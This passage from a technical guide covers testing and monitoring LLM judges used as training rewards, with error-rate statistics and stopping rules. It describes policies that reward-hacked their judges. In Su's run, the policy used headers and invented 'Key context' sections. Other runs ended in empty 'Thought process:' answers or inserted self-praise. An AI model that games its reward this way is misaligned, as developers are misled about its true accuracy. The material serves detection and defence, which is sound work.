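| Picture visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct answers visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No comparison by program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses is almost the same in every row, so it is again a poor guide. The false positive rates support the earlier suggestion to extract the answer before showing a judge the reference. But a false positive rate of 18% on adversarial responses still leaves many errors for a policy to exploit.

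Yu and colleagues compared training with the method to training with rewards based only on an exact check of the final answer. The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks, and the untrained model scored 73.5.

| Training set | Final answer only | Rubric method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and scores on many benchmarks held up for longer during training. Yu and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores of both methods. They compared complete methods, so the results don't show how much the compulsory criteria contributed. Most of the benchmarks have short answers that are easy to check. Nobody has tested whether the method would stop a policy from writing the longer, less accurate medical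 answers that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. A compulsory criterion can't penalise a false claim that the rubric doesn't cover.

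## Testing the judge before training and watching it during training

Published accuracy figures measure how well a judge graded other models' responses, often with a different prompt. Before using a judge as a reward, a developer should test it on the policy's own responses, with the same prompt, settings and answer extraction as in training. Extraction matters because it determines what the judge receives. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, for example, the judge received only the last 1,000 characters of a response that had no boxed answer.

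### Labelling a sample by hand

The first step is to have people label a sample of the starting policy's responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should label each response, so that the developer also learns how clear the criterion is.

The developer should then report errors by answer type, because an overall rate can hide a type that the judge often gets wrong. The counts below are invented. The last column gives the highest false positive rate (FPR) compatible with the counts at 95% confidence.

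| Answer type | Wrong responses | Accepted by the judge | FPR | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 180 | 0 | 0% | 1.7% |
| Multiple choice | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| Short text | 60 | 6 | 10% | 19% |
| All | 300 | 6 | 2% | 3.9% |

The judge looks good overall but accepts a tenth of the wrong text answers. It made no errors on the 60 responses in the multiple-choice row, but 60 is too few to rule out a false positive rate of almost 5%.

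The limit for a test without errors is easy to calculate. If the true FPR is p, the judge rejects all n wrong responses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A judge that makes no errors in 300 trials could still have a false positive rate (FPR) of about 1%, because a judge with that rate has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of making none. Only wrong responses count as trials, so if the policy is right half the time, the developer has to label about 600 responses to get 300 trials, and many more to get 300 for every answer type. Even a 1% FPR produces about 41 false rewards per step in a batch of 8,192 responses, half of them wrong.

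The developer can sample more of the rare kinds of response, but must then weight the results. Lyu and colleagues compared the labels from their answer-checking program with blind hand labels on 200 responses. The two sets of labels agreed on 195, or 97.5%. Weighting each group of responses by its size raised agreement to 99.7%.

A hand-labelled sample will usually miss rare exploits. If the policy writes a certain string in one of every 1,000 responses, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it. A program can search a much larger sample for known patterns. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for this purpose, which was only about 5% of what one of their training runs produced. If a pattern never appears among 4,000 responses, its frequency is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. These frequencies and the judge's FPR for each pattern together give the judge's exposure.

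### Editing responses so that the right verdict is known

The second step needs few or no new labels. The developer takes responses whose correct verdict is known and edits them in ways that should either preserve or reverse that verdict. Suppose the question is "How long is the tunnel?" and the reference is "2.5 km".

| Edit | Response | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Other unit | "2,500 metres" | Accept |
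| Other wording | "It runs for two and a half kilometres." | Accept |
| Formatting only | "2.5 km" in bold type under a header | Accept |
| Wrong unit | "2.5 miles" | Reject |
| Reference mentioned and then rejected | "Some maps give 2.5 km, but it is 3.1 km long." | Reject |
| Wrong answer with formatting | "3.1 km" in bold type under a header | Reject |
| Wrong answer with an invented source | "A 2019 survey measured it at 3.1 km." | Reject |
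| No answer | "Thought process:" | Reject |

The judge should also grade a plain "3.1 km". If it rejects that but accepts the version with headers, the headers changed the verdict. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) similarly pairs a plain correct answer with a wrong one that has professional formatting, added confidence or an invented authority. In one pair, the wrong answer cites a made-up paper as proof that phones die if they charge past 100%.

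*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied such edits to programs that check arithmetic answers, tool calls and short pieces of code. Each program had a deliberately faulty version and a strict one, and a case that only the faulty version accepted indicated a flaw to fix. The faulty arithmetic checker used the first number in a response and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference on these cases, and then tightening the numeric tolerance cut the number to zero.

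Ray's tasks are toy problems and the bugs are planted, but some of the practical lessons also apply to language-model judges:

- Count the responses that the checker can't read. A validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls, which looks perfect, but it had failed to parse all 80. For a judge, the equivalent is output without a usable verdict.
- Test correct answers alongside wrong ones. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and a stricter checker accepted none. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, but the stricter one could parse only 76% of the test cases, compared with 90% for Math-Verify, so it may reject correct answers in other formats.
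- Keep some edits out of the repair process. Ray changed the surface form of the cases and the faulty checkers still accepted about as many. When a program then collected the accepted cases and varied them further, every new case fooled the faulty checker.

That last procedure imitates a policy in training. A simple search that submitted responses from a fixed pool and received only the reward found an exploit in the arithmetic checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials.

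Ray's strict checker isn't definitive either. The ten Math-Verify errors were responses that contained the right value in running text but didn't mark it as the final answer. Whether such responses deserve a reward depends on the developer's criterion.

### Correcting a judged score

The error rates from the labelled sample also help to interpret the judge's scores. Judged accuracy is the same quantity as the expected reward in the earlier formula, and solving that formula for the share of correct responses gives

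true accuracy = (judged accuracy − FPR) ÷ (recall − FPR)

If recall is 90%, the FPR is 2% and the judge accepts 46% of responses, true accuracy is (0.46 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

The precision of the corrected score is limited by how precisely the error rates are estimated. With 1,000 judged responses, and error rates estimated from 300 correct and 300 wrong ones, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 54%, a margin of four points. Judging a very large number of responses shrinks the margin to about two points. Labelling 600 responses without a judge would give a margin of four points, so this judge is worth using, but a less accurate one may not be. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges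 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than direct labelling.

They also show how to divide the labels between correct and wrong responses to get the narrowest interval for the accuracy estimate. In the example, that would mean labeling about half as many wrong responses as correct ones. But a developer preparing a training run needs to know the FPR itself and should label more wrong responses than that.

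### Why the correction fails when the policy changes

The formula requires the judge's recall and false positive rate to be the same on the labelled sample as on the responses it later grades. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the share of correct responses changes. It fails if the policy starts to make different mistakes, as happens when the policy learns an exploit.

Suppose true accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, and half of the wrong responses become a string that the judge accepts 60% of the time. If the judge still accepts 2% of the other wrong responses, its false positive rate (FPR) is now 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 60%, or 31%.

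| | Before training | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| FPR | 2% | 31% |
| Judged accuracy | 46% | 54.6% |
| Corrected with the original FPR | 50% | 59.8% |
| Corrected with the new FPR | 50% | 40% |

The corrected score rises by almost ten points while the policy gets ten points worse. The corrected estimate is less accurate than the uncorrected 54.6%.

Fresh labels solve the problem, and a small number is enough to detect a change this large. In the example, about 2% of accepted responses are wrong before the change and 34% after it. If people label 20 accepted responses, the chance of finding at least three wrong ones is about 1% before the change and more than 98% after it.

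*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure in a comparison of two models rather than two stages of training. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B. A Mistral Large judge scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The 95% interval excluded zero, so the wrong result looked statistically significant. The judge was much better at grading Qwen, with a Youden's index (recall minus FPR) of 0.38 compared with 0.09 for Gemma. The paper's judges were far weaker than a good equivalence judge, which makes the failure extreme, but a judge's error rates can also differ between an early and a late checkpoint of a policy.

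Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction if the values differ. Similar values are no guarantee. On mathematics questions, the difference between the models was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction turned a 0.3-point lead into an 8.9-point deficit. The most reliable alternative in Fiedler's tests starts from labels for the model in question:

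estimate = labelled accuracy + λ × (judged accuracy on all responses − judged accuracy on the labelled ones)

The weight λ becomes small when the judge is poor, so a poor judge has little influence. For biology, this method at least put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### A policy that learned headers and "Key context" sections

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, April 2026) describes a training run in which the reward judge and the test judge failed together. It was one of 16 runs in which Su trained four models with GRPO on four data mixtures, for a project on teaching models when to abstain. In this run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference, using the original SimpleQA grading prompt, and a grade of "correct" earned a reward of 1.

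Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, judged accuracy jumped from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA questions, which were not in the training data. GPT-4o graded both tests, so the SimpleQA result was not independent evidence of improvement. No other run showed such a jump, and its suddenness made Su suspicious.

Su first checked whether each response contained the reference or its significant words. The table shows the results on 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training.

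| Policy | Judged correct | Contains the reference | Judged correct without containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% | 12% of those judged correct |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed data | 4.7% | 10.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

The reference-match check misses correct answers phrased in other words and counts responses that mention the reference but settle on something else. In three of the rows, the last column is based on very few responses, since 4.0% of 150 is six. But the judge accepted 47 of the suspicious policy's 150 responses, and only 10 of the 150 contained the reference, which is too large a gap for rewording to explain. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of that policy's responses, and 16.0% contained the reference.

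Su then had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. The scores on SimpleQA stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of the responses got the same grade every time. Repeated judging can't show whether a stable grade is right, but here it ruled out chance as the cause of the errors. A majority vote would not have helped, because the grades rarely changed.

The policy's responses had become longer and more structured. On HotpotQA, 59% had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. About 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% elsewhere.

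To test whether layout affected the judgments, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullet points to responses from several policies without changing their answers, then had them judged again. A second model, which the post labels "GPT-5 (o3)", repeated the reformatting. The table shows the percentage judged correct.

| Policy and test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the second model |
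|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mixed data, SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Before training, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed data, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

GPT-4o's reformatting raised the other policies' scores by 7 to 13 points. The suspicious policy lost a few points in three of its four tests, and Su concludes that it was already using the layout the judge scored highest. But it gained ten points in the fourth test, which doesn't fit that explanation.

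### How much of this was formatting

Su attributes the inflated scores to layout alone, but changes in content may also have contributed. The "Key context" section adds invented claims that seem to support the answer, so it resembles the made-up sources in the edited responses above as much as a header. The reformatting models could also have known the answers to some questions and changed the content, which would also fit the larger gains with the second model. Su doesn't report how many reformatted responses contained the reference, which would have helped settle this. Using a program to add headers and bold type without changing the words would be a cleaner test of layout.

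*Judging the Judges* (2026) had five judges choose between plain and formatted versions of the same content. On 30 pairs that people also rated, four of the judges preferred the formatted version 73–97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, which is the model that Su's policy fooled, showed almost no preference, choosing the formatted version 53% of the time. However, Su's judge graded single responses against a reference, and a preference between two versions may not carry over to that task.

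The case has other limits:

- It is one run of 16, described in a blog post.
- With 150 questions, the 31.3% has a margin of about seven points either way.
- The curves reach about 95% on SimpleQA, but the score at the end of training is 31.3%. The post doesn't explain the gap, which is far too large to be sampling error. The policy may have partly abandoned the exploit, or the two evaluations may have differed in some way.
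- Su replaced the judge's prompt with a five-line one that asks only whether the two answers are semantically equivalent, and reports no exploitation since. But 15 of the 16 runs had been normal with the old prompt. If each run has a one-in-16 chance of failing, the next 16 runs would all be normal 36% of the time even if the new prompt were no better. The change also reduced the randomness of the verdicts, so two things changed at once.

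Su could run a controlled test with little effort by grading the saved responses with both prompts and comparing how many wrong ones each accepts. Until somebody does that, the case is a good example of how to diagnose a judge but weak evidence for any particular prompt.

### What to monitor during training

The training record alone can't reveal errors the judge accepted, so at least one signal has to come from outside it. The most useful signal is a second judge that never supplies the reward. At each check, both judges grade the same responses, and the developer tracks the difference between their scores. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o this way to show that the model in training was exploiting their fine-tuned judge. With 8,192 responses per training step, checking 1,000 responses every ten steps adds only about 1% to the number of verdicts.

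The second judge should come from a different model family and have a different prompt, and the developer should also test it on the edited responses. Su used GPT-4o for both the reward and the separate test, which inflated the scores on both. For short answers, the reference-match check can serve as an additional, independent grader and takes almost no compute. It is useful even if it is inaccurate, as long as its errors stay about the same during training.

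Response length is easy to measure, but exploitation can move it in either direction. Responses shrank to a few words in the run that ended in "Thought Process:" and grew longer in Su's run. Longer responses can also mean that the policy has learned to reason more thoroughly, so a change in length is a reason to read some responses but doesn't prove exploitation. The median and the share of very short responses are more informative than the average.

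A program can make more specific checks by counting headers, bold type, stock phrases, lone symbols and missing final answers, separately for accepted and rejected responses. Lyu and colleagues wrote detectors for their 14 patterns that flag a response only if the pattern dominates it. The detectors flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions and agreed with two annotators on all 150 responses they labelled. Such detectors find only patterns that somebody has described, so the developer can also look for new ones by listing the most common openings and the responses that recur word for word across questions with different references.

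In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a planted feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a particular layout. This let them separate the reward for quality from the bonus. They tracked two smoothed signals, the gap between the reward with and without the bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature, and dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both had crossed a threshold. Exploitation began in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478.

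In five of these six runs, the feature became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps of that point, so a check every 100 steps could come too late. The exception was the layout, which was hard for the policy to produce. Exploitation of the layout developed so gradually that its estimated start ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds.

General benchmarks may not show that training has gone wrong. The policy that learned to praise itself when trained on instruction-following data scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

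### A rule for stopping

It is best to set the rule before training, because a rising reward makes it tempting to explain warnings away. The following thresholds are a reasonable starting point for a judge that begins with high precision:

1. Every ten steps, grade 1,000 responses with both judges and update the length and format counts.
2. If any format or repeated response has gained five percentage points since the start, or the median length has changed by half, have people label 20 accepted responses.
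3. Pause training if at least three of the 20 are wrong.
4. Also pause if the training judge's score has risen by three points more than the second judge's at two checks in a row.

If the judges disagree on 4% of the 1,000 responses, chance moves the difference between their scores by about 1.2 points either way, so a three-point difference is much larger than chance would explain. In Huang and colleagues' run with xVerify-3B, which the policy did not exploit, the difference never reached half a point. Lyu and colleagues used the five-point threshold and required it at two tests in a row. When they varied it between 2.5 and 10 points, or required only one test, they counted 9 to 12 exploited patterns in the same 24 runs, so the count depends little on the exact threshold. The limit of three errors in 20 suits a judge whose accepted responses are about 98% correct at the start. At 92.5%, it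 would cause a false alarm in almost one check in five, so the developer should label more responses or allow more errors.

After pausing training, the developer should label more of the accepted responses, find out what they have in common, and add examples to the set of edited responses. The judge then has to pass the whole set again, because a policy often develops a new exploit once an old one stops working. Training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the first warning. A later checkpoint already produces the exploit more often, so if the judge is still vulnerable to it, the policy would receive more false rewards from the first step.
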